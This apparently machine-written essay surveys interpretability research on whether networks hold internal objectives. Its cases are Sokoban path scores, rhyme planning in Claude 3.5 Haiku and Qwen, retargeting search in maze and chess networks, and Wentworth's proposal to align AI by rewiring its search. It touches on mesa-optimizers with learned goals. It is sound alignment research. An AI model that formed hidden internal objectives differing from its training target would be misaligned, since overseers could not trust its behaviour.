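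An assessor can try to distinguish an explicitly represented objective from a tendency by intervening on the network. Changing one candidate's score should change whether the network selects that candidate, and changing a marker should direct the network toward a different outcome. A tendency has no single quantity to change, and removing components may weaken the behavior but won't redirect it.

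### A scoring signal in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box sits on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network trained to play this game has a plan, a model of how moves work, and a signal that ranks competing paths.

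The network is recurrent, so it applies the same weights repeatedly and carries its internal state from one move to the next. It has three layers and runs through them three times per move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the level. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found 59 that represent paths. In one, a high number on a square means a box will later move down from that square. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves up to 50 steps ahead, so the network can store one plan for a square in the near future and another for the same square later.

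To test whether these channels hold the plan, the researchers erased most of what the channels had carried over from earlier moves. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%, and doing it to 37 random path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. They also rewrote channels to make the network choose a different move. This worked in 86.3% of attempts with the box channels and 53.2% with the channels for the player's own movement. Earlier researchers who tried this using probes succeeded in 82.5% and 20.7% of attempts, respectively. Some of the probes' weight was on channels that correlated with the plan but didn't cause the moves.

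The model of moves is in the weights that update each square from its neighbors. These weights extend a path one square at a time, forward from a box and backward from a target, either straight or around a corner. When a path hits a wall, the wall square gets a negative number, which spreads back along the path and weakens it until another path can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by making the numbers at a wall positive. The network stopped backtracking and drew its path through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change stopped a path from weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-range channels and 48.9% in the short-range ones.

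When a box could go two ways, the stronger path suppressed the weaker one. Deleting the weights between the two directions left both paths active. The size of the numbers in a path channel therefore serves as a score. It rises or falls with what lies farther along the path and determines which path stays active.

This score differs from the reward used in training. The network received 10 points for solving a level and 1 for placing a box on a target, and it lost 0.1 for every move, so shorter paths earned more reward. In one test, the researchers started the network with two partly drawn paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer path because the weights that extend straight lines had given that path a stronger signal. When the longer path was three squares short and the shorter path was two, the network chose the shorter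 one.

So the score doesn't measure length. In ordinary play, short paths usually connect first, so the network appears to be minimizing length. Separating the two criteria required an intervention on the network's internal state, and an assessor who only watched it play might well have inferred the wrong one. The network also has an output that estimates future reward, which an assessor could easily mistake for its objective. But that output is there for training and plays no part in choosing moves.

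Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they have found a mesa-optimizer that acts in an environment. This is a reasonable reading of the 2019 definition, since the network builds candidate paths, works out some of their consequences and selects among them by signal strength. Signal strength works as a score because it responds to distant consequences and determines which candidate wins, even though it is only the strength of a signal and the same numbers also represent the path. The more serious limitation is that the account is incomplete. Twenty-one channels have no clear label, and small, apparently irrelevant changes to a level sometimes change which path the network chooses. The researchers did find the same main structures in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

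The Sokoban study shows that training can produce a scoring signal that nobody designed. It does not show that training on prediction does so, because the Sokoban network was rewarded for outcomes, and each of its moves changed what it saw next. The network is also not a transformer.

### Planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence of a goal inside a language model comes from rhyming poetry. A model could generate most of a line without regard to the rhyme and select a suitable word at the end, or it could select the last word in advance and generate a line that leads to it.

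Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the second process in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained an auxiliary model to re-express the computations in Haiku's MLP layers as 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognizable concepts. They then traced how the features influenced one another and tested the resulting account by intervening in Haiku itself.

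The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made "habit" a much more likely ending. Adding a feature for "green" could make the line end in "green". These interventions worked at the newline but at none of the other positions the researchers tried.

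The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different transition that suited "habit". They also added "rabbit" or "green" at the newline in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. It often adapted the rest of the line too. For example, in a couplet about boxes of books, it wrote about stories that make pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit".

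This is strong evidence that Haiku can represent a later word in advance and write toward it, but how often it does so is much less clear. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their auxiliary model missed some features. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are cases where it worked.

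### Why decoding a later word does not show a goal

Many earlier claims about planning relied on probes that predicted a model's later output from its current activations. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain why such predictions aren't enough to show planning. If a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe applied at 4 could probably predict that the model will output 10 three steps later. But the model only has to add two to the last number, so it can reach 10 without representing 10 in advance, and nothing it does at 6 or 8 prepares for 10.

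Hanna and Ameisen therefore require two things before they will say that a model engages in latent planning:

- **Forward planning:** the model has an internal representation of a word or concept, and this representation causes the model to output that word or concept more than one token later.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write a context that suits the word or concept.

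A model can plan forward without planning backward. A model completing "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent Austin by the time it has read "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would be forward planning. But the model can predict "is" without knowing which city will follow, so it probably isn't planning backward.

They also checked an earlier claim that probes had revealed planning in stories. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence introducing a new animal, and trained probes on the activations at the prompt's last token to predict which animal would appear. In Llama-3 8B, the probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on a measure where 1 is perfect. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the output switched to the other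 prompt's animal less than 10% of the time.

This result is limited because the models could still read the original story from earlier positions. But the sentences showed little sign of preparation either. A typical one introduced "a small, curious fox", using adjectives that would suit many other animals.

*Before the Choice* (2026) recommends that researchers match each claim about future outputs to a comparison that can rule out the alternatives. To claim that a later word is present, a researcher needs a probe that beats a guess from word frequencies. To claim that the model plans backward, the researcher has to show that changing the representation changes the earlier words in a way that suits the new ending. A change in the earlier words is not enough by itself, since almost any large disturbance would cause one.

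### Planning one word ahead

English articles provide a small but clean test. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should output "an" if the next word will be "accountant" and "a" if it will be "bookkeeper". Anticipating the job title directly lowers a predictor's loss. Suppose the right probabilities are 60% for "accountant", 10% for "auditor" and 30% for "bookkeeper". The right probability for "an" is then 70%, which gives a loss of about 0.36 when "an" is the next token. A model that always gave "an" a probability of 20%, regardless of the job, would have a loss of about 1.61. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* gives a similar example, in which a model has to anticipate "astronomer" to choose "An".

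Hanna and Ameisen gave this task to Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using descriptions of 458 jobs and objects. About three-quarters of them required "a", and every model got more than 80% of these right. When the right answer was "an", the two smallest models always chose "a", the 4-billion and 8-billion models did progressively better, and the 14-billion model was right more than 80% of the time.

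Inability to work out the answer does not fully explain the smaller models' failures. In a similar task, the models had to complete sentences about how many animals remained after some had left. The smaller models could do the subtraction but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

To see how the successful models did it, the researchers used transcoders, auxiliary models that split an MLP's computation into features as in the work on Haiku. They found features for the planned word, such as "accountant", already active before the article. These activated other features that promoted "an". The researchers then made two interventions on the planned-word features:

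- They set the features to zero in cases where a model had answered correctly. The models got worse at predicting "an", while "a" was almost unaffected.
- They multiplied the features by five in cases where a model had answered wrongly. The models got much better at predicting "an", again with almost no effect on "a".

Multiplying randomly chosen features by five did not help. It would make sense for only one article to be affected if "a" is the default and the planned word matters mainly when it must override that default. The second intervention also worked on the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they have at least part of the mechanism. When they failed on "an", they had far fewer planned-word features active than when they succeeded.

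The "accountant" features might instead promote "an" directly because the two tokens often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planned-word features while holding the other features fixed. This had much weaker effects and harmed performance as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore passes through intermediate features that select the article. A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but this is less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where they found a similar mechanism.

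The evidence for backward planning is good here, but it only covers the word immediately before the planned one. It is also weaker for a Spanish version of the task, in which the model had to choose between "el" and "la". Few planned-word features appeared in that version, and intervening on them had little effect.

### Planning a whole line

Rhyming couplets require planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model to write 985 first lines on topics such as wildlife and growing old, then had the five smaller models complete the couplets. The 14-billion model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time and matched at least the vowel about 80% of the time.

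The larger models mostly wrote the second line with little planning and without choosing its last word in advance. As the end of the line approached, features that detect it became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line, where features for its sound were available. The models used that sound to find a rhyme. Boosting the end-of-line detectors made most of the models rhyme more than two tokens early. Suppressing them reduced the rate of successful rhymes to below 20% in all but the smallest model, even on couplets that the models had previously rhymed.

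The researchers next tried to replace the planned rhyme. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its sound and boosted those from a couplet with a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the condition for forward planning. The words in the middle of the second line also changed more than random sampling would explain.

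However, the new words didn't help the model reach the new rhyme. The researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the altered one, then had the model complete each while still pushing it toward the new rhyme. The model was about equally likely to produce that rhyme for both lines. If it had been choosing words to lead to the new rhyme, the rhyme should have been more likely after the altered line.

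Hanna and Ameisen did find some planning over short phrases. In a few of the couplets, for example, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". Boosting such features in ordinary stories sometimes produced both the word and a phrase to suit it. But even with the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of attempts produced the word in a coherent passage adapted to it. They conclude that planning improves with scale, but that planning several tokens ahead is still rare at the sizes they studied. Those models are small by current standards, so the improvement with scale matters more than the low rates.

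In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report backward planning much more widely, in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They computed the average difference in activations between first lines with one rhyme and those with another, then added a multiple of it at a single token near the end of a new first line. When they pushed one model toward rhymes with "light", its second line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

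Their main test of preparation, which didn't involve a push, was to delete the last word of a couplet's second line and have the model complete the line without seeing the first. In all the models, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance. This shows that the second lines lead toward their endings, but the cause could be the couplet's subject rather than a plan to rhyme. First lines that end in "night" or "bright" are often about light, and so are their second lines. A line that begins "Bathed in a golden" is then likely to end in "light" because of its subject, whether or not the model planned a rhyme.

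The two groups also measured different things. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the altered words made a new rhyme easier while they were still pushing the model toward that rhyme, and a strong push could hide a small benefit of the altered words. On balance, the results support weak preparation in many models, but they don't establish that these models usually choose an ending and build the line around it.

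### Where the rhyme is stored

If a model plans before starting the second line, the newline is a natural place to store the plan, as Haiku seems to do. Ma and Rui (2026, *Where's the Plan?*) tested this in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes at the newline could predict the coming rhyme, and did so better in larger models. But in general text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

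They then replaced the activations at the newline with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Doing this at every layer produced the other rhyme in 67% of completions in Gemma-3-27B, but in at most 7% in each of the 13 other models. In nearly all of those 13, replacing the activations at the last word of the first line worked far better, with success rates of 76% for the largest Qwen3 model and 75% for the largest Llama.

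Most of the models therefore had information at the newline that they didn't use, and still took the rhyme from the rhyming word itself. In Gemma-3-27B, the source of the rhyme moved from that word to the newline at around layer 30. Replacing only what five attention heads had copied from the word to the newline produced the other rhyme 57% of the time. These rates come from only five pairs of prompts, and the effect varied a lot between pairs, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is large.

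The location affects what the assessor can conclude. A representation of the sound of "fright" at the word "fright" is a record of the input. Replacing it with the sound of "fear" is much like editing the prompt, so the model may then write a line ending in "appear" without having planned ahead. The forward-planning condition is therefore too easy to satisfy at the last word of the first line. Features for "rabbit" on Haiku's newline are better evidence, since that word appears nowhere in the prompt.

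### Which of these models are predictors

Much of this evidence comes from models with further training, which are not strictly predictors.

| Models | Training beyond prediction | What the researchers examined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey and colleagues) | Yes | Features and interventions |
| Qwen-3, main experiments (Hanna and Ameisen) | Yes, to follow instructions | Behavior, features and interventions |
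| Qwen-3 Base (Hanna and Ameisen) | No instruction training | Behavior only |
| Gemma, Llama and Qwen (Maar and colleagues) | Both kinds of model | Behavior and interventions |
| Gemma, Llama and Qwen (Ma and Rui) | Not stated | Probes and interventions |

The base models are the closest to pure predictors. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 Base models were slightly better than the instruction-trained versions at choosing between "a" and "an", probably because the task resembles ordinary text. The base models were worse at choosing between "is" and "are" in the subtraction task, where only the instruction-trained models eventually did well on "is". The first result suggests that prediction alone can teach a model to anticipate the next word. But Hanna and Ameisen didn't trace features in the base models, so we don't know whether the mechanism is the same.

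Maar and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this point, because they intervened in base models as well as instruction-trained ones. The instruction-trained models generally rhymed better, but pushing a base model toward a different rhyme also worked in most cases.

Training on prediction may only weakly encourage models to plan far ahead. During training, the text supplies the correct "an" even if the model gave it a low probability, so a failure to prepare for "accountant" makes one prediction worse but doesn't affect the next. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that further training may encourage more planning if models have to continue from their own output.

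### Is a planned word an objective?

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes Haiku's planned rhyme as a "goal state" that the model represents in advance and uses to shape the line. This description has some merit, because replacing the planned word changes both the ending and the words leading up to it, just as turning a thermostat's dial changes both the temperature and how long the heater runs.

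But the planned word alone is not an objective function. It would have to be part of something that scores alternatives, and none of these experiments found a part of the model that writes several possible lines and checks how well each leads to "rabbit". Both research groups that traced the features for the planned word found that they also respond to the word in ordinary text, so the features aren't specific to goals. In the article task, the planned word is a step in calculating a probability. To work out that "an" should have a probability of 70%, a model has to estimate which jobs might come next, but it doesn't need to favor any of them.

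A further test is to introduce an error and see how the model responds. Hanna and Ameisen gave models the wrong article and recorded whether they still produced the expected noun. The larger models did so more than 80% of the time with the right article, but even the best did so only 30% to 40% of the time with the wrong one. This may understate their persistence, because a model given "a" could still reach "accountant" by writing "a certified accountant", and a test of the next word alone would miss this.

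The subtraction task gives a clearer result. When the text already contained the wrong verb, the small models still gave the right number, but the 14-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models often changed the number to fit the verb, answering "1" after "is" even when more animals remained. The 14-billion-parameter model did this despite having shown the strongest signs of planning. We would expect this if the planned number is an intermediate result that the model recalculates as the text changes. A model with the number as its objective would have looked for another way to state the correct number.

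Nobody has identified a quantity inside these models that measures success at writing text that rhymes or is grammatical, though it may be fair to describe the model's behavior as pursuing that objective, with the planned word as a subgoal. The sample poems from Haiku also don't suggest a strict check for rhyme. When Lindsey and colleagues added "green" at the newline of a couplet whose first line ended in "Claude", the model ended the next line with "green", although the two words don't rhyme. This is only weak evidence against a check, because a strong enough intervention could override one. For now, the tendency to rhyme is best treated as spread through the weights.

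The most promising place to look for a score is where the "rabbit" and "habit" features are both active. An assessor could replace "carrot" in the first line with "cigarette", which should make "habit" fit better without changing the rhyme. If the "habit" feature grows stronger and the "rabbit" feature weaker, their strengths may reflect how well each word fits. The assessor could then restore the original line and change only those strengths, to test whether Haiku's choice of ending changes with them. If it does, that would show that Haiku scores candidate endings, though the score might only estimate how likely each ending is.

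Tracing back from a single word can also miss an objective that slightly influenced thousands of outputs, because it might not determine any one of them, leaving no obvious token to start from. Hanna and Ameisen propose starting instead from a broader action, such as refusing a request, by finding the direction in the activations that corresponds to it. The language-model studies found no scoring function, but until researchers have used this approach more widely, that is weak evidence that language models don't have one.

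## Testing whether an internal process can be given a different goal

An assessor who finds something that looks like an objective inside a network can replace it and see what the network does next. This tests retargetability, which in *The ground of optimization* requires that a microscopic change can give the system a new target and that the system still optimizes afterward. Scrambling a robot's memory will stop it from carrying a vase to the hall table, but the robot is retargetable only if some small change makes it carry the vase somewhere else.

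Flint's vase-moving robot passes this test, the ball in the valley fails it, and a tree is an intermediate case. To change the shape of a tree's leaves, someone would have to alter the genetic code in all of its cells at once, which is a tiny change to each cell but a huge one overall. A network that stores its goal in many places could resemble the tree, so an assessor who edits only one of them might wrongly conclude that it has no goal to change.

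A process can be given a different goal even if it doesn't search. A thermostat, for example, can be set to a new temperature, but it never compares options. The test is therefore most useful on a process that already shows some signs of search.

### Wentworth's proposal

In 2022 Wentworth proposed using retargetability to make AI systems safe. His post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, makes two assumptions. One is that training produces a general-purpose search inside the network, which can plan for many different goals. The other is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which in this context means that the network forms concepts close enough to human ones to include something like "what the user intends". If both assumptions hold, developers could:

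1. Find the internal concept that they want the system to aim for.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that this concept becomes its goal.

Suppose an assistant searches for answers that a rater would approve of, and uses its concept of the user's intention only to interpret requests. The developers would replace the rater's approval with that concept as the target of the search. Wentworth argued that this would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the problem of making a network's internal objective match the intended one.

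Wentworth also listed several difficulties. Developers probably wouldn't find the target ready-made in the network, so they would have to compose it from the network's concepts. They might have to repeat the procedure throughout training to keep a partly formed search from acquiring a bad goal. They would still have to choose the right target, and he didn't think the method was robust enough for a superintelligence, which could be disastrous if its target were slightly wrong.

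An assessor can run these three steps as an experiment. Success would be strong evidence that the network has a search with a replaceable goal. Failure is harder to interpret, because the assessor may have picked the wrong concept, the wrong process or the wrong connection.

### Would a network learn a search that serves many goals?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the systems we care about would work this way. He thought Wentworth's assumption was a very specific claim about intelligence, supported by fairly weak arguments. He also objected that search is inefficient. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten or a million, but then its success depends mostly on generating good candidates. For example, a chess network might propose ten moves that all tend to win, then choose the best. If someone reverses only the final choice,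 the network will play the worst of those ten moves, which still tends to win.

Wentworth replied that search doesn't have to mean guessing and checking. The search algorithm A*, for example, uses a heuristic, a rule of thumb for deciding which paths to explore first. Shah thought that anyone who changed the goal would also have to change the heuristic, and that there was no clear way to do so. Wentworth answered that a system can generate heuristics by relaxing a problem, which means temporarily ignoring some of its constraints. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest route to the exit is a straight line, so a search can start with the squares that have the shortest straight-line distance to the exit. If the exit moves, the search can use the same formula to calculate the new distances.

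Writing as johnswentworth, he added that heuristics usually depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone with a full calendar should probably start by finding a free slot, whether they are planning a workout or a vacation. He also argued that training favors compact solutions, and that one search routine that serves many goals is more compact than a separate routine for each.

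Another commenter on the proposal gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish. Its search could in principle work for any goal, but it is fast because it relies on heuristics that are useful only for winning. If the goal were instead to have as many pawns as possible, its rules for judging whether a move is likely to win would no longer guide the search, and its table of solved endgames would be useless. The commenter expected most training tasks to reward such specialization. One reply was that these specialized systems would not be general intelligences, and that general intelligences pose most of the risk.

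A trained network could easily contain both heuristics that take the goal as an input, such as straight-line distance, and heuristics with the goal built in, such as an endgame table. After a successful edit, the network might pursue the new goal clumsily because some of its heuristics still fit the old one, so an assessor should measure how much competence the network retains.

Shah also asked what would happen to the part of the system that normally chooses goals for the search. Wentworth said he would change only the outermost call to the search. A route planner redirected from Seattle to Denver, for example, could still use the same search to find its way to towns along the route. Shah accepted that a network could plausibly be built like this, but still expected real systems to be tuned to their training tasks, with search playing a smaller role. He also doubted that anyone could retarget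 an adult human's search, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought this would basically work, since people already take on very varied jobs, but expected the result to be quite different from a normal human.

The argument is weaker for a single forward pass of a transformer. Ivan Vendrov, commenting on the post about general-purpose search, pointed out that a search that calls itself mainly helps recurrent networks, which can reuse the same weights. A transformer reuses its weights only from one token to the next, so such a search is more likely in a rollout than in a single pass. A predictor's outermost task is also probably to predict the next token. A search for good chess moves would then be an inner call, and redirecting it might barely change the output if later layers are predicting a weak player.

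### Finding the right concept

Even if a network has a retargetable search, its representation of the desired concept may be too crude to serve as a goal. A network tends to learn concepts only as precisely as its training task requires. A concept of "what the user intends" might be accurate enough for interpreting ordinary requests but inaccurate for evaluating the unusual plans that a search would find.

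*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) provides a simple example of this kind of error. The agent received a goal as input and moved toward places whose internal representation resembled the goal's. It went to the nearest such region even when it could have reached the goal by a shorter path. When the researchers gave a patch of the environment the same representation as the goal, the agent often detoured through it on the way to the real goal. An assessor who changes a network's target should therefore test the network with close imitations of the new target present.

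### Changing the prompt, the activations or the weights

Changing the prompt is the easiest intervention and usually the least informative. If someone asks a language model to argue the opposite side of a debate, its output will change completely, but this doesn't show that the prompt has redirected an internal search. A predictor's output should change even without such a search, because different text now fits the input.

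A network's internals may respond strongly to a changed input for reasons that have nothing to do with goals. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, a network that predicts human chess moves and takes the player's Elo rating, a measure of skill, as an input. At each rating setting from 700 to 2500, Litman removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn and recorded how much the score of a given move changed. For moves that attacked the king and queen at once, the average depth of the heads that mattered increased with the rating, by 0.52 to 0.88 layers in the eight-layer network.

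The average depth also increased for blunders, even though they became less probable as the rating rose, so the higher probability the network assigns to good moves doesn't explain the result. The increase also wasn't clearly larger for three-move checkmates than for one-move checkmates. The results therefore give little reason to think that a higher rating makes the network look further ahead. Its task at every rating is to predict what a human would play.

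Researchers learn more from changing an input if they have already traced the process that uses it. In the path-finding transformers that Saparov and colleagues studied, naming a different goal vertex gives a known process a new target.

If the assessor changes the activations but not the prompt, the prompt can't explain a change in the output. A reliable effect shows that the output depends on the edited quantity. But that quantity could represent a goal, a fact about the world, or an estimate of who is speaking or playing.

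Changes to the weights apply to every input and can alter tendencies that no single activation controls. However, the assessor may install a new process instead of redirecting the old one. Retraining a chess network on thousands of games in which players try to lose would probably make it lose, whether or not it had a search to redirect. Producing the new behavior by changing a few weights, without supplying examples of that behavior, would be much better evidence that an existing process had been redirected.

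The boundary between changing activations and changing weights isn't sharp. Karvonen (2024) notes in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* that adding a fixed vector to the residual stream has the same effect as adding it to a bias, a set of constants stored with the weights. The size of a change and how much information it supplies therefore matter more than where it is made.

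### A chess predictor that plays better after an edit

Karvonen trained transformers to predict the next character in the records of 16 million human chess games, without giving them the rules. A probe on the larger, 16-layer network could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. The trained network had apparently learned to estimate skill because this helps to predict a player's moves.

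To change this estimate, Karvonen computed a skill vector by subtracting the average activations in 2,000 games by weak players from the average in 2,000 games by strong ones. He then added or subtracted a multiple of this vector while the network played 5,000 games against Stockfish at its lowest level. The table gives the larger network's win rates, with draws counting as half a win.

| Starting board | No edit | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
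|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Adding the skill vector helped much more after random moves than on the standard board, probably because random moves resemble beginners' play. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. The network was therefore predicting weak play in positions where it could have played much better.

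The edit changed how well the network played, but there is no sign that it changed a goal. Weak players generally try to win too, but make more mistakes. To show that a goal had changed, an assessor would need an edit that made the network try to lose, for instance by giving away its pieces. Adding the skill vector to that edit should then make the network better at losing. If the skill vector brought back good moves instead, the edit meant to make the network try to lose had probably just made it play badly.

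Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, examined what changes with skill in Maia-2, an earlier network that also predicts human moves for a given rating. They collected more than a million positions in which it blundered at low ratings but found the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate on average. Their accuracy barely varied with the rating, so the network still had this information when it predicted weaker players' moves.

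The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which contains 8.2% of the network's parameters. In the lowest rating group, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. Without changing the weights, strengthening internal features related to the relevant concept raised the share to 42.7%, while strengthening random features raised it to only 16.3%. These results support the similar interpretation that the skill vector in Karvonen's experiment changes how the network uses information it already contains.

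Retraining the final layer is much weaker evidence that a goal can be replaced. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate final layer for each concept, using the best moves as the right answers, and much of the improvement disappeared when they applied these layers to other concepts. If retraining had made a single switch from "predict this player" to "win", more of the improvement should have carried over. The experiment also doesn't show where the network normally adjusts for skill, because the rating affects its earlier attention layers.

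### Redirecting a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) came closer to changing a target. They studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went toward the top-right corner. Using three measures of distance, they correctly predicted which it would do in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

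About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers, that tracked the cheese's position. They replaced these channels' activations with activations from other mazes and checked whether the most probable move changed at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. It changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

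They then set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in a single channel, to a large positive value. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this across many squares, they removed the cheese and calculated the average probability of each correct step on the direct path to the chosen square. In small mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

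These figures are per-step probabilities, not success rates. If each step has a probability of 0.647, the chance of ten correct steps in a row is only about 1.3%. The network can recover from a wrong step, so it may still arrive more often than that. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, which suggests the network had other ways of tracking it. The edits also worked less well in larger mazes and for squares far from the usual path to the top-right corner, and they could not send the network to every square.

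The edit may also have changed what the network registers about the maze without changing its goal. If a network heads for cheese, making it register cheese in another place will send it there. By Flint's definition this still counts as retargeting, because the system moves to a different place after a small change. Wentworth's proposal requires more, since the network's goal would have to change from cheese to something else. An assessor could test this by putting several kinds of object in the maze and looking for a single edit that sends the network to a different kind, wherever that object is placed.

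Results from other agents need the same care in interpretation. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that editing a Sokoban agent's internal state changed the routes it planned for itself and its boxes, as read by probes. Changing these routes doesn't amount to giving the agent a new goal for the puzzle. In *ManipScope* (2026), researchers replaced a robot controller's internal representation of the future with one from a run that had a different target. The robot's predicted actions changed, but the researchers could not establish that the new actions served the new target. They recommend checking the direction of a change, since almost any disturbance can alter an action.

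### When to say that a process is retargetable

An assessor should call a process retargetable only if a small edit makes the system reach the new target from many starting points, about as reliably as it reached the old one. The assessor should fix the edit before running the test, because an edit adjusted for each starting point could itself supply the solution. It also helps to try random edits of the same size for comparison, and to disturb the system on its way to the new target. If the system is still optimizing, it should recover and continue toward that target.

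The test should include several new targets. Mini and colleagues made the maze network more likely to go to the top-right corner by adding a vector to its activations, but the network already went there in some mazes. Strengthening one of two learned tendencies doesn't show that the network can be given other goals.

Some of the new targets should be nearby. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) describes a planner that takes its target as a separate input, so the target can be set directly, and uses a fixed predictor to compare possible actions. When the target was the final goal, the planner succeeded in only 9.2% of attempts on average. Learned intermediate targets raised this to 55.7%, with the same predictor and the same rule for choosing actions. A network that fails to reach a distant target may therefore have had its goal changed successfully but be unable to plan that far.

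The maze edit is small enough and partly meets the requirement to work across many starting points and targets, but it is not reliable enough. Karvonen's skill vector was small and worked across thousands of games, but it did not introduce a new target. Injecting a planned rhyme into Claude 3.5 Haiku changed the end of a line fairly reliably, but nobody has shown that the planned word was the goal of a search. We still need an experiment that traces a search in a network trained only to predict, changes the search's goal with a small edit, and shows that the network then reaches the new goal about as well as the old one.

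## Deciding what an internal objective is about

Suppose an assessor finds a search inside a language model that is writing chess moves, and the score that the search uses to choose between options rises as checkmate approaches. The score might be about a symbol in the text, a position in the game that the text records, or the pieces on a real board, so its rise is not enough to show that the model's objective is to win. Only a preference about the real board would be a preference about the outside world.

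We can distinguish these by imagining that a robot arm carries out the model's moves on a wooden board and a camera adds a written report of the board to the model's input. Chess records mark checkmate with the symbol #.

| What the objective concerns | In the chess example | A case that separates it from the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the context | Giving each move the probability that this player would choose it | A weak player could give checkmate but would probably miss it |
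| A later token | Writing # | The record follows a style that leaves out # |
| A described state | Checkmate in the recorded game | The arm drops a piece, so the board no longer matches the record |
| A state of the actual world | Checkmate on the wooden board | |

The small networks that fitted a rule to their context were optimizing how well the rule fit that context. Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes, which are later tokens, but nobody has shown that these rhymes are objectives.

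### Fit to the context or a later token

An assessor can collect positions in which checkmate is available and present them to the model as coming from games between players of different strengths. If the model's objective is only to fit the data, the probability it gives the mating move should match how often players of that strength find it, whereas if the objective is to write #, the symbol for checkmate, the probability should be higher than that for every group.

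The assessor has to compare probabilities here, because the model's most probable move can mislead. Suppose 40% of beginners find the checkmate and the rest split evenly among six other moves. A perfect predictor gives the checkmate 40% and each alternative 10%. A program that always plays the most probable move will checkmate every time, so the predictor will seem far more strongly directed at winning than the players it predicts.

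Jiao and colleagues ran a similar test on Maia-2, using good moves instead of checkmates. Changing only the rating raised how often the network chose the best move from 14.4% in the lowest group to 89.4% for ratings from 1800 to 1999. At the ratings where it had not yet switched to the best move, 93.7% of its choices didn't address the main problem in the position, for instance by neither moving nor defending a threatened piece. The researchers had selected positions where the rating matters, so these figures don't measure how common the effect is. They do show that Maia-2 isn't simply optimizing for the best move, since changing the rating is enough to make it choose a blunder.

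### A token or a described position

To separate the text from the position it describes, Karvonen edited a chess network's internal representation of the board. In each of 5,000 positions, he erased a piece the network was about to move and left the written record unchanged. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the larger network's moves would have been legal on a board without that piece, and most of the rest moved the missing piece. With the edit, 92% were legal. The network's moves therefore depend on its internal representation of the board, although the edit also made its representation of some other pieces less distinct.

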